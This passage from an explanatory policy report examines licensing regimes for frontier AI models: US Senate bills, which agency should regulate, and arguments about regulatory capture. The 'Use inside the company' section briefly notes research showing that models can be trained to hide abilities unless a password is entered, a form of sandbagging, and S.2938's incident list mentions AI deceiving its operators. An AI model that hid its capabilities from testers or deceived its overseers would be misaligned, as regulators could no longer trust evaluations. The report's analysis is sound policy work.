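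The FDA also lets a software developer describe future updates in its original application and then make them without a new approval, though a new use still needs one. This arrangement would probably have covered Larkfield's fix to its safeguards, but not the laboratory robots. It would matter most to a company that updates its models every few weeks, which might otherwise always be under review. *Certified Safe*, which dates from 2024, assumes that developers release a new generation of models about every one or two years.

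In 2023, mandatory fees from companies paid for roughly half of the FDA's budget of about $8 billion. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed similar fees for AI developers above a certain size, so that the regulator would have enough money of its own and less need for funding that creates conflicts of interest. It also wanted third-party audits as part of the approval process.

The three papers differ on what should come first. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards and expertise before turning to licensing. *Certified Safe* suggests that a government could first require approval before release, then add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves. The Ada Lovelace Institute would start with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, and tighten the requirements as the regulator learned from the applications. This last approach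 would give officials experience early, but the first approvals would not be strong evidence that a model was safe.

Some critics would require approval for particular applications instead of the underlying model. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argued that the FDA's approach works best for applications, where it is easiest to check that a product is safe and effective. It doubted that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted part of this, and proposed that high-risk uses also need approval from the agencies that already regulate them. But it kept the approval for the model itself, because a flaw there could spread to many products before those agencies reacted.

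AI Now's objection is strongest for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, which depend on where and how people use the model. It is weaker for a few extreme dangers. For example, a health regulator testing a program that schedules appointments would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

### Open weights and changes by outsiders

If Larkfield had published Kestrel's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its suspension would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues advised developers not to publish a frontier model's weights until that appeared sufficiently safe. *Certified Safe* calls for separate requirements for open release. Testers would have to fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. Kestrel would fail that test because it scored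 52 percent without its safeguards.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to restrict or remove a model that proved harmful. That would make the model harder to find, but it would not delete private copies, and none of the three designs includes a way to recall them.

A developer could also publish a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Another company could then train it further with 5 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the regulator counted each company's work separately, it would review neither. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

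Outsiders can also fine-tune a model without its files if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer can then restrict what customers do, and the agency can test the service before approving it, as it did with Kestrel. But *Certified Safe* would regulate models, not the products that other companies build with them, so a firm that fine-tuned an approved model to advise doctors would not normally need a certificate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's second approval for high-risk uses would fill this gap, and the institute would also have developers document the changes they expect others to make. Criminals would not apply for that approval, however, so the tests before release would still have to include harmful fine-tuning.

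### Use inside the company

If a license covered only wide release, Larkfield's engineers could use Kestrel for months before release without one, and the company would never need one if it decided not to sell the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the regulator to be told about large training runs in advance, but its proposed approval comes before a model goes on the market, so a purely internal model might never need approval. The development license that Anderljung and colleagues describe would at least require good security and a risk assessment before training.

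*Certified Safe* covers internal use most completely, at least in theory, because it treats such use as a form of deployment that needs approval. The requirements would differ from those for a public release. For example, a model might need fewer tests for bias if only trusted employees had access.

This would be hard to enforce. Larkfield could secretly copy Kestrel the day training ended and use the copy while the board was still reviewing the tests. It could also submit one model for testing and use another. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Volkswagen similarly installed software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The deception ended in 2015 after an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators.

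*Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and developing technical checks to confirm that the model a company uses is the one the agency tested. It also points out that a company that needs approval for every new model has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator. This incentive would weaken if the company believed its internal model was so valuable that future approvals didn't matter.

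### Abilities gained after approval

Users of an approved model can find better prompts and tools for it, and they can also run it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 2 percent of attempts, but a separate program can recognize a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A test that allowed only one attempt would have made the model look almost harmless. The extra computation used for repeated attempts does not count toward a threshold based on training computation.

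*Certified Safe* would have testers use the best tools available when the developer applies, then repeat the tests periodically after release with newer tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a short reassessment about every three months and another before any large update. The FDA's interval of six to 12 months would probably be too long, since a new technique can spread among users within weeks. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice.

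Reassessment is useful only if the developer can still restrict the model. Larkfield could limit how many times a customer ran Kestrel on the same problem or disconnect it from a risky tool. It could do neither with an open-weight model, so the testers would have to estimate before release how much future tools might increase the model's capabilities.

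## Which agency would have issued the licenses?

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration because the United States has no agency for AI. Between 2023 and 2025, senators and one advocacy group drafted five bills that would have created a regulator or given the job to an existing department.

In May 2023 Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, both Democrats, proposed a commission for online platforms in the Digital Platform Commission Act. Two months later Warren and Graham proposed a different commission, which would license the largest platforms. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a draft law for Congress with permits for advanced AI. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four other senators proposed a new Commerce Department office in the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal chose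 the Energy Department in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938). Only the Warren–Graham bill and the Center's draft contained a true license.

| Proposal | Type of control | What it covers | Who decides | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet–Welch | General oversight | Online platforms, including some AI services | Five commissioners | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, May 18, 2023 |
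| Warren–Graham | Company license | Dominant platforms, by sales and number of users | A licensing office in a new commission | Referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, July 27, 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | Permits | Advanced AI systems | A new federal agency | Publication as a model bill, April 9, 2024 |
| Romney and colleagues | Notification and a blocking power | General-purpose or weapons-related models above 10²⁶ operations | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, December 19, 2024 |
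| Hawley–Blumenthal | Testing as a condition of release | All AI systems above 10²⁶ operations | The Secretary of Energy, who cannot refuse a release | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 29, 2025 |

The bill tracker LegiScan lists no action after the first day on either the Bennet–Welch or the Warren–Graham bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks the Romney bill as defunct. The sponsors introduced that bill about two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired. LegisLetter, another tracker, shows S.2938 still in committee.

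### Two commissions for platforms

Bennet first introduced his bill in 2022. He reintroduced it with more explicit coverage of AI two days after Altman called for an agency at the hearing, which had given the idea momentum, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). The new definition of a platform included online services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes," a phrase that Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) highlighted. A chatbot website would probably have qualified, but a model that a company used only on its own computers would not have.

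The commission could have written rules, demanded information and ordered a platform to stop a violation, but nobody would have needed its permission to release a model. The word "licensee" appears once in the text, in a sentence that closely follows the 1934 law that created the Federal Communications Commission.

The bill's strictest rules, such as audits of algorithms and public risk assessments, were for "systemically important" platforms. To qualify, a platform needed significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts. That describes Facebook better than ChatGPT, where most people talk only to the model, so the best-known AI product of the day might have been exempt from these rules.

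A platform that knowingly broke the law could have faced penalties of up to 15 percent of its annual global revenue. It could have appealed any order to a federal appeals court within 30 days. People who said a platform had harmed them could have sued it or complained to the commission, which would have had 180 days to issue an order.

The Warren–Graham commission would have had an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest Federal Regulatory Commission* explains that the bill measured dominance by a combination of annual sales and monthly users in the United States. To keep its license, a company would have had to comply with dozens of rules on matters such as competition and privacy. The office could have revoked the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" if the company had harmed people and done nothing to address the harm.

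Few of those rules were designed for AI models. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* suggests that a rule about notifying users of content moderation might have required chatbots to disclose when they blocked a prompt. A large social network would have needed a license even if it had no frontier model, while a startup with few customers could have trained even the most dangerous model without one.

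### Permits and emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy's draft proposed the agency closest to the one Altman had described. This agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have issued permits. The draft also provided for monitoring AI hardware, changing civil liability rules and using emergency powers. The Center hoped congressional offices would adopt all or part of the draft.

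Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticized the emergency powers. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe replied for the Center that Chilson had exaggerated how long they would last. Chilson had said six months, but the powers would lapse after two unless the president approved them. Two months would still be a long time for a company whose product the agency had shut down by mistake. The Center later published a revised draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

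### The review office in Commerce

The Romney bill covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. At 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, Larkfield's hypothetical model Kestrel would exceed the bill's threshold. Before releasing it, Larkfield would have to run an evaluation designed by the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and submit the results with a written notice.

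The evaluation would compare how well a person could create such a threat with Kestrel and without any frontier model. With fine-tuning, Kestrel had raised novices' score from 29 to 52 percent. The Under Secretary in charge of the office would then decide whether to open a review. A review would have to end within 90 days, and the Under Secretary could then prohibit the release if Larkfield had not done enough to reduce the danger.

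The office of Senator Angus King, a sponsor, compared these evaluations to the work of CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. Companies often notify CFIUS voluntarily and wait for its answer because the president can force them to undo a deal. That threat would matter less to a developer that had already published its model's weights.

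This makes it important whether a developer had to wait for the review, which the bill did not expressly require. Larkfield would have had to send its notice before releasing Kestrel, but it would have broken the ban on deployment only if it released Kestrel after the Under Secretary had prohibited deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap by issuing regulations on timing. Developers also faced a risk of delay, because the 90 days began only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice, and a slow office could have put that off.

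The definition of a covered model was also flawed because it included only models "accessible to users in the United States." A company could have argued that an unreleased model was not yet accessible to anyone.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A blocked developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a limit of 90 days for either. The bill set out no procedure for appealing to a court.

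The office would also have collected information about hardware. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of large data centers would have had to report their locations. The threshold for a data center was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days, but real training runs use only part of a data center's theoretical capacity, so it would probably take a month or more. The office would have learned from the reports where someone could train a covered model. The reporting requirement was a weaker version of Microsoft's proposal to license the data centers themselves.

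### The testing program in Energy

S.2938 would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Larkfield would have to take part and, on request, hand over Kestrel's code, training data and weights. It could not release Kestrel outside the company unless it complied. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

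Energy Department testers would try to defeat Kestrel's safeguards, using techniques at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers, and then give Larkfield a formal report on the risks. Even if the report included the 52 percent result, Larkfield could release Kestrel and let customers fine-tune it, because the bill sets no passing mark and gives the Secretary no power to refuse.

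It is less clear whether Larkfield could release the model before the testers finished, because the bill neither defines "participate" nor sets a deadline for the tests. A Secretary could decide that a developer had not participated until testing was complete, and so delay a release for months. The bill also has no appeal procedure, so a developer that disagreed would have to risk the daily fine or sue under general law.

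Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal regulatory oversight of developers, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must supply information or face a penalty. It predicted that the program would grow into active regulation. The bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on certification, licensing requirements and whether to create a new agency. Two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the department to gather evidence before Congress decided on licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

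The tests would cover much more than weapons. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market, as well as attempts to deceive a system's operators. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a program that operates outside its intended scope, so some ordinary software faults might count.

Only Congress could change the compute threshold under either S.2938 or the Romney bill. Under S.2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law. Under the Romney bill, the Secretary of Commerce could only have recommended changes to Congress. The 2026 Claude models that fell below the threshold would have stayed outside both bills until Congress acted.

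### A new agency or an existing one?

In *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, a summary of their bill, Bennet and Welch (2023) argued that Congress kept responding to technology companies too late and too narrowly. They pointed out that Congress had created expert regulators for powerful new industries before. According to TechTarget, Bennet argued that the FTC and the Justice Department, which do most of the federal oversight of digital platforms, lacked the expert staff and resources to sustain it. The proposed commission would have prioritized hiring people with backgrounds in computer and data science, and would have had a research office with at least 20 employees.

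Altman, Marcus and Microsoft had also called for a new agency. One advantage of such an agency is that it would be clearly responsible for the models it approved. Without one, if a general-purpose model helped someone make a weapon, health, banking and transport regulators could each say that the model was not their concern.

IBM's Christina Montgomery was the best-known advocate of relying on existing regulators, arguing that they understood their own industries and could act sooner. The deadlines in the bills support her point about speed. The Energy Department had 90 days to start its program. The Commerce Department had 180 days to open its office and up to a year from the law's passage to write its rules and design the evaluation. The first deadlines for Bennet's commission came 180 days after the Senate confirmed three of its members, so they could have fallen much later.

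Writing rules could also have been slow. Bennet's bill would have created an 18-member advisory council, with a third of its members from the platforms or their trade associations. If the commission asked the council to develop a rule, the council could not vote for at least 180 days, and public comments would take at least another 45. Formal rulemaking could therefore not begin for at least 225 days, though the commission could also write rules without the council.

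A new agency would also have overlapped with existing ones. The Warren–Graham commission would have shared its jurisdiction with the FTC and the Justice Department, according to the announcement from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Bennet's bill would have required any federal agency investigating how platforms affected competition or consumers to consult the new commission. Two agencies may catch problems that one would miss, but they could also give a company conflicting instructions.

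Montgomery's argument about industry knowledge is weaker for frontier models. No existing agency regulates general-purpose models, so none has long expertise in them. Commerce and Energy do have staff who know about export controls, computer security or nuclear weapons, which would help with some of the dangers.

The Romney bill would have combined the two approaches. It would have created a new office, and eight existing bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies' salaries. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the bill as the first in Congress to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems," even though the bill did not include permits.

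Blumenthal warned in 2023 that new agencies would fail without money and expertise, and the bills differed widely in how much money they provided. Bennet and Welch's bill would have authorized $100 million for the commission's first year, rising to $500 million a year from 2027. The Romney bill would have authorized $50 million in total. S.2938 authorizes no money, so the Department of Energy would have to use its existing budget to build a testing program for the most advanced models within three months.

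OpenAI has since moved toward favoring an existing agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan, published in June 2026, to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

### Priorities and the president

The choice of agency would also have affected which risks officials took most seriously. The Commerce Department promotes American business and controls exports of sensitive technology, and the Romney bill reflected both roles. It aimed to reduce extreme risks while keeping the American AI industry ahead of foreign adversaries, and it required its Under Secretary to have a background in national security. An official in that position might worry much more about a model that helped Chinese hackers than about one that gave bad medical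 advice, which the bill did not cover.

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It has powerful computers and scientists with security clearances, so it is a natural place for secret tests of dangerous models. But the public might learn little from those tests, because S.2938 would send the detailed reports to the developers and the recommendations to Congress without requiring that either be published. The department also has less experience with labor markets and civil liberties, which the bill would have it study.

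The Atomic Energy Commission is an awkward precedent for asking the same department to promote a technology and regulate it. Until the mid-1970s, it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress broke it up because the two jobs conflicted, giving the licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the rest to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Graham's comparison with nuclear regulation therefore supports a separate licensing agency more than a program inside Energy or Commerce.

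Bennet's commission would have treated AI mainly as a matter of consumer protection, competition and public debate. Its seven stated purposes included making algorithms fair, transparent and safe, but none mentioned weapons or loss of control. The commission would probably have needed help from the security agencies to judge a model like Kestrel.

A commission, however, would have been harder for a president to direct. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce or Energy at any time. Under the Romney bill, one presidential appointee would have decided whether to block a model and another would have heard the appeal, so a president could have pressed both to clear a favored company's model or delay a rival's. Bennet's five commissioners would have served five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. Companies could have challenged the commission's orders directly in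 court, and the commission could have collected information from platforms without clearance from the White House budget office.

That independence was limited, because the president would choose the chair and the bill did not restrict the grounds for removing commissioners to misconduct or neglect. Even such a restriction may not protect them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, although the law that created the agency restricts the grounds for removal.

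A president or the Senate could also weaken a commission by leaving seats empty. Bennet's commission would have needed three members to do business. Having fewer would be a nuisance for an agency with only general oversight, but it would prevent a licensing commission from approving any new model. For about six months in 2017, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had too few members to vote, and companies waiting for its approval could not start building major gas pipelines.

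## Would licensing have protected the largest companies?

Many critics of the 2023 proposals expected licensing to benefit the largest companies. They made three arguments, any of which could be right without the others. The motive argument is that large developers asked for licensing to gain an advantage over rivals. The entrenchment argument is that a license would cost small developers more relative to their size, whatever the large ones intended. The capture argument is that licensed companies could put pressure on the agency, which would gradually come to serve them. Altman could have been sincere and still have proposed a law that kept startups out of the market, and a law that a company backed for selfish reasons could still have made everyone safer.

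### "Bootleggers and Baptists"

"Why AI Will Save the World," a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the case that licensing would protect the largest companies. Andreessen compared the push to regulate AI to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they believed alcohol did harm, and "bootleggers" supported it because they expected to get rich selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he cast people who feared the technology as the Baptists and companies that would profit from regulation as the bootleggers, and he argued that the bootleggers win.

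Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail," and he pointed out that the same banks had since become much larger. But they might have grown just as much without the law. On a podcast the next month, he said more bluntly that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He thought they wanted protection from open-source software as well as from startups.

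In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led Google's first deep-learning team, similarly accused some large companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules, such as licensing, that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought regulating large models made no more sense than regulating powerful electric motors, since either could go into a harmless product or a weapon. He preferred to regulate applications, with stricter rules for those that reached more people. In an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea."

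In a post that Futurism reported, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." Alex Ratner, a professor at the University of Washington who runs the startup Snorkel AI, called Altman's proposal "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI." He feared that it would end the academic and open-source work that had made the technology possible, according to BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). But Florian Douetteau, who ran Dataiku, another smaller software company, welcomed the proposal, though he said the hard part would be keeping up with innovation.

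Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more worried about enforcement. He argued that a government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people from training frontier models without permission, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules (TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*).

### Did the large companies want licenses?

The argument about motive has two premises: that the large companies wanted licensing, and that they wanted it for commercial gain. The first is true of only some of them. OpenAI and Microsoft called for licenses in 2023, but Amodei asked for mandatory tests, IBM saw no need for a new agency, and Google told the Commerce Department it preferred relying on existing regulators. Meta promoted open models. By December, Fortune (2023) described a face-off between Meta and IBM on one side and Google and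 Microsoft on the other.

Lobbying records do not settle the question. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. But federal disclosure forms list the topics and bills lobbyists worked on, not which side they took, so these figures cannot show how many companies lobbied for licensing.

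Most information about industry influence is private, so Wei and colleagues, then at RAND and Harvard, held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from governments, universities, think tanks and similar organizations, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone at a company developing general-purpose models. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, but that reason is much weaker now. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars.

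These interviews are better evidence of what informed outsiders feared than of what companies wanted. The sample was small and not random, and few of the interviewees would have known a company's private strategy. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had also supported licensing in Senate testimony, though the study itself does not recommend it.

OpenAI's conduct outside the Senate does not fit Andreessen's theory well. In 2022 it lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman called regulation "essential" in his testimony but 15 months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. A company that wanted expensive rules to burden its rivals would have had reason to support more of them. OpenAI may have liked the goodwill it earned by calling for regulation, or may have wanted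 only rules it helped design. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

In an interview, a former congressional staffer suggested a more modest commercial motive. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, because it would avoid new costs while its competitors had to catch up. This seems more plausible than a plan to form a cartel, and it would explain why a company might support one safety law and oppose another. However, a company that had adopted good safety practices for honest reasons would also want the law to require them.

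Critics renewed the accusation of regulatory capture in 2026. By July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all called for outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning officials about powerful open-weight models, which compete with the closed models they sell. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among the critics who said closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). In September, the investor Joe Lonsdale warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, even though he owned a stake in Anthropic (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026)).

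Even then, the companies did not act together. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter that same month, promoted by the head of NVIDIA, in support of open models.

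The critics also had business interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and he sat on Meta's board. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away models that licensing might have restricted. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they serve the accuser's business. A legislator can't tell from any of this whether licensing would be good policy, because a law's effects don't depend on who asked for it.

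### Who could afford a license?

The argument that licensing would entrench the largest companies assumes that a license would cost a smaller developer nearly as much as a large one, that the law would cover the large companies' current or potential rivals, and that the cost would keep some of those rivals out.

Invented figures can show how these premises interact. Suppose a license costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and security, whatever the size of the model. That is 1 percent of a $1 billion training budget but 50 percent of a $20 million one. Suppose also that the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That much computing costs $100 million when the law takes effect, and the price falls by 30 percent a year, to $49 million after two years and about $17 million after five. The table shows the cost of a license as a share of three budgets, assuming that the budgets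 stay the same and are spent entirely on computing.

| Training budget | No threshold | Threshold, at the start | Threshold, after 2 years | Threshold, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $80 million | 12.5% | Exempt | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| $20 million | 50% | Exempt | Exempt | 50% |

At first the threshold spares startups and independent researchers, as Altman said he wanted. After five years it protects neither of the smaller developers. By then a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might be far behind the leaders, so the smallest developer would lose half its budget for little gain in safety. Raising the threshold regularly would prevent this, but under both the Romney bill and S.2938 only Congress could have changed it.

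Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. A law with that threshold would have exempted some of Anthropic's leading 2026 models along with any small rival's, so it would not have entrenched Anthropic or regulated those models. A threshold based on a company's revenue would continue to exempt small firms as computing got cheaper, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

The assumption of a fixed cost is partly realistic. A government could charge fees that rise with a company's size, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed. But testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen requires about as many volunteers for a small developer as for a large one. Waiting also costs money. A startup that spent $2 million a month on salaries would spend $6 million during a 90-day review, while a large developer could keep selling its previous model.

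The drug industry offers some evidence that approval rules can favor large firms. In a 1990 article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation reduced research productivity mainly at smaller companies. Larger companies lost some productivity too, but reduced competition increased their sales by more than enough to make up for it. Drug trials often cost far more than $10 million, so the effect of licensing on AI companies would depend heavily on how many tests the agency required.

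Defenders of licensing reply that high training costs already keep small firms away from the frontier. Altman told the Senate that very few companies could afford to train models like GPT-4, which he considered an advantage because the agency would have few companies to watch (Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*). For a developer spending $1 billion, another $10 million in licensing costs would rarely decide whether to go ahead. But this argument holds only if training stays expensive. Ratner agreed that the cost had kept large models mainly in the hands of the technology giants, and he feared that early regulation would make their lead permanent. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* also suggested waiting a year or two before passing a major bill.

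A license might require developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which open-weight developers could not do even if they had ample money. A licensing threshold would exempt open models only while they lag behind the frontier. In August 2026 Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, had reached frontier-level performance. If American law had required a license and Kimi K3's developer had not obtained one, American businesses might have had to stop using the model, and some would have become customers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

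The entrenchment argument is strongest here, because the license could remove a competitor that had both the money and the skill to reach the frontier. Whether that would be bad depends on the model. If the model could help novices make biological weapons, a legislature might accept less competition to keep it off the market. If the tests showed nothing worrying and the developer was refused a license only because it could not promise a recall, the public would lose a cheap product and gain little.

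The license might also fail to keep open models out. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). While he was chairman, the agency shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected people to keep using open models without permission, but he also thought licenses would enrich the established companies. These predictions partly conflict, because a license that rivals can easily ignore gives its holder little protection. Both could still come true if large businesses obeyed the law and hobbyists did not.

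### Would the agency have served its licensees?

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so a company that persuades an agency to adopt a good rule has not captured the agency. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later scholars added cases in which companies weaken the rules. By this broader definition, if industry lobbying helped to defeat licensing and the public was worse off, the absence of licensing could be a result of capture.

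A critic who predicts that the companies would capture a licensing agency has to show that the agency would depend on them, that they could use this dependence to win favorable decisions, and that nobody else could correct those decisions. The dependence is easy to show, because the agency would need the companies to explain their models and would hire from the same small group of experts as they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

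*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that companies can capture a regulator without corruption. An official might think a company's preferred test was the best one because only the company's engineers had tried any. Officials might also hope to work for the company later. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected more people to move between government and industry once AI rules existed, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

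The small number of companies Altman described would therefore make the agency's work easier but regulatory capture more likely. If only four companies applied for licenses, the staff would hear from the same lawyers and engineers every month, while a startup that might apply in three years would have no one to represent it. Marcus warned the senators about capture by a few big companies at the same hearing where he proposed an FDA-style review.

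Critics often cite airlines and broadcasting as industries where licensing came to serve the companies it regulated. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Wheeler, who came to see a license as a "golden ticket" for its holder, wrote that broadcasters had persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of the public duties attached to their licenses.

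Both examples differ from the AI proposals because the agencies had reasons to limit the number of licenses. The Civil Aeronautics Board asked whether the public needed another airline on a route, so established airlines could argue that it did not. The FCC had to exclude most applicants because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. An AI agency that judged only safety could license every developer that passed. Congress could reduce the risk further by forbidding the agency to consider whether the market needed another model. Even without capture, OpenAI might still have an advantage, because the agency might review its tenth model faster than a newcomer's first if it already understood OpenAI's methods.

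The weakest part of the prediction is that no one could correct a captured agency. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed conflict-of-interest rules and a right for injured people to sue, which a captured agency could not have removed. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more technical experts in government and stricter limits on officials' later jobs. Most of their interviewees doubted that making lobbyists disclose more would be enough. Other industries could also try to use a licensing agency to slow AI down, which would hurt the large developers too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and health care providers, among others.

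### Capture without a license

Companies can also capture rules that do not require a license. Under a disclosure law, they have an interest in deciding what counts as a useful disclosure. If the law lets each developer choose its own tests, a company can publish the ones its model passes and say little about the rest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had already seen companies share favorable examples and withhold important facts, and mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

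Voluntary promises can also influence later laws. In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees identified agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) as an important way for industry to shape AI policy. One said companies' announcements, such as Anthropic's safety policy and the 2023 White House commitments, "essentially set the agenda for regulation." This can be useful when the companies have good ideas, but legislators who copy a promise into law may never ask whether it was strict enough.

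Private auditors and standards bodies are vulnerable for similar reasons. An auditor that wants more work from a developer has a reason not to fail its model. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings about technical standards, but most charities and universities cannot. Hassabis's 2026 proposal for an industry-funded standards body would need strong federal oversight to avoid this problem. Companies that try out new products with regulators in a sandbox may also learn their competitors' plans and start to behave like a cartel, as Reason has warned.

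Small companies also lobby for rules that favor them. Cédric O, a former French minister who became a co-founder of the startup Mistral, lobbied for a change to the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to raise the act's compute thresholds so that it would cover fewer advanced models. A higher threshold is the usual way to protect startups from the cost of a license, so legislators would have to work out whether a company asking for a higher threshold wanted to help newcomers or to escape regulation itself.

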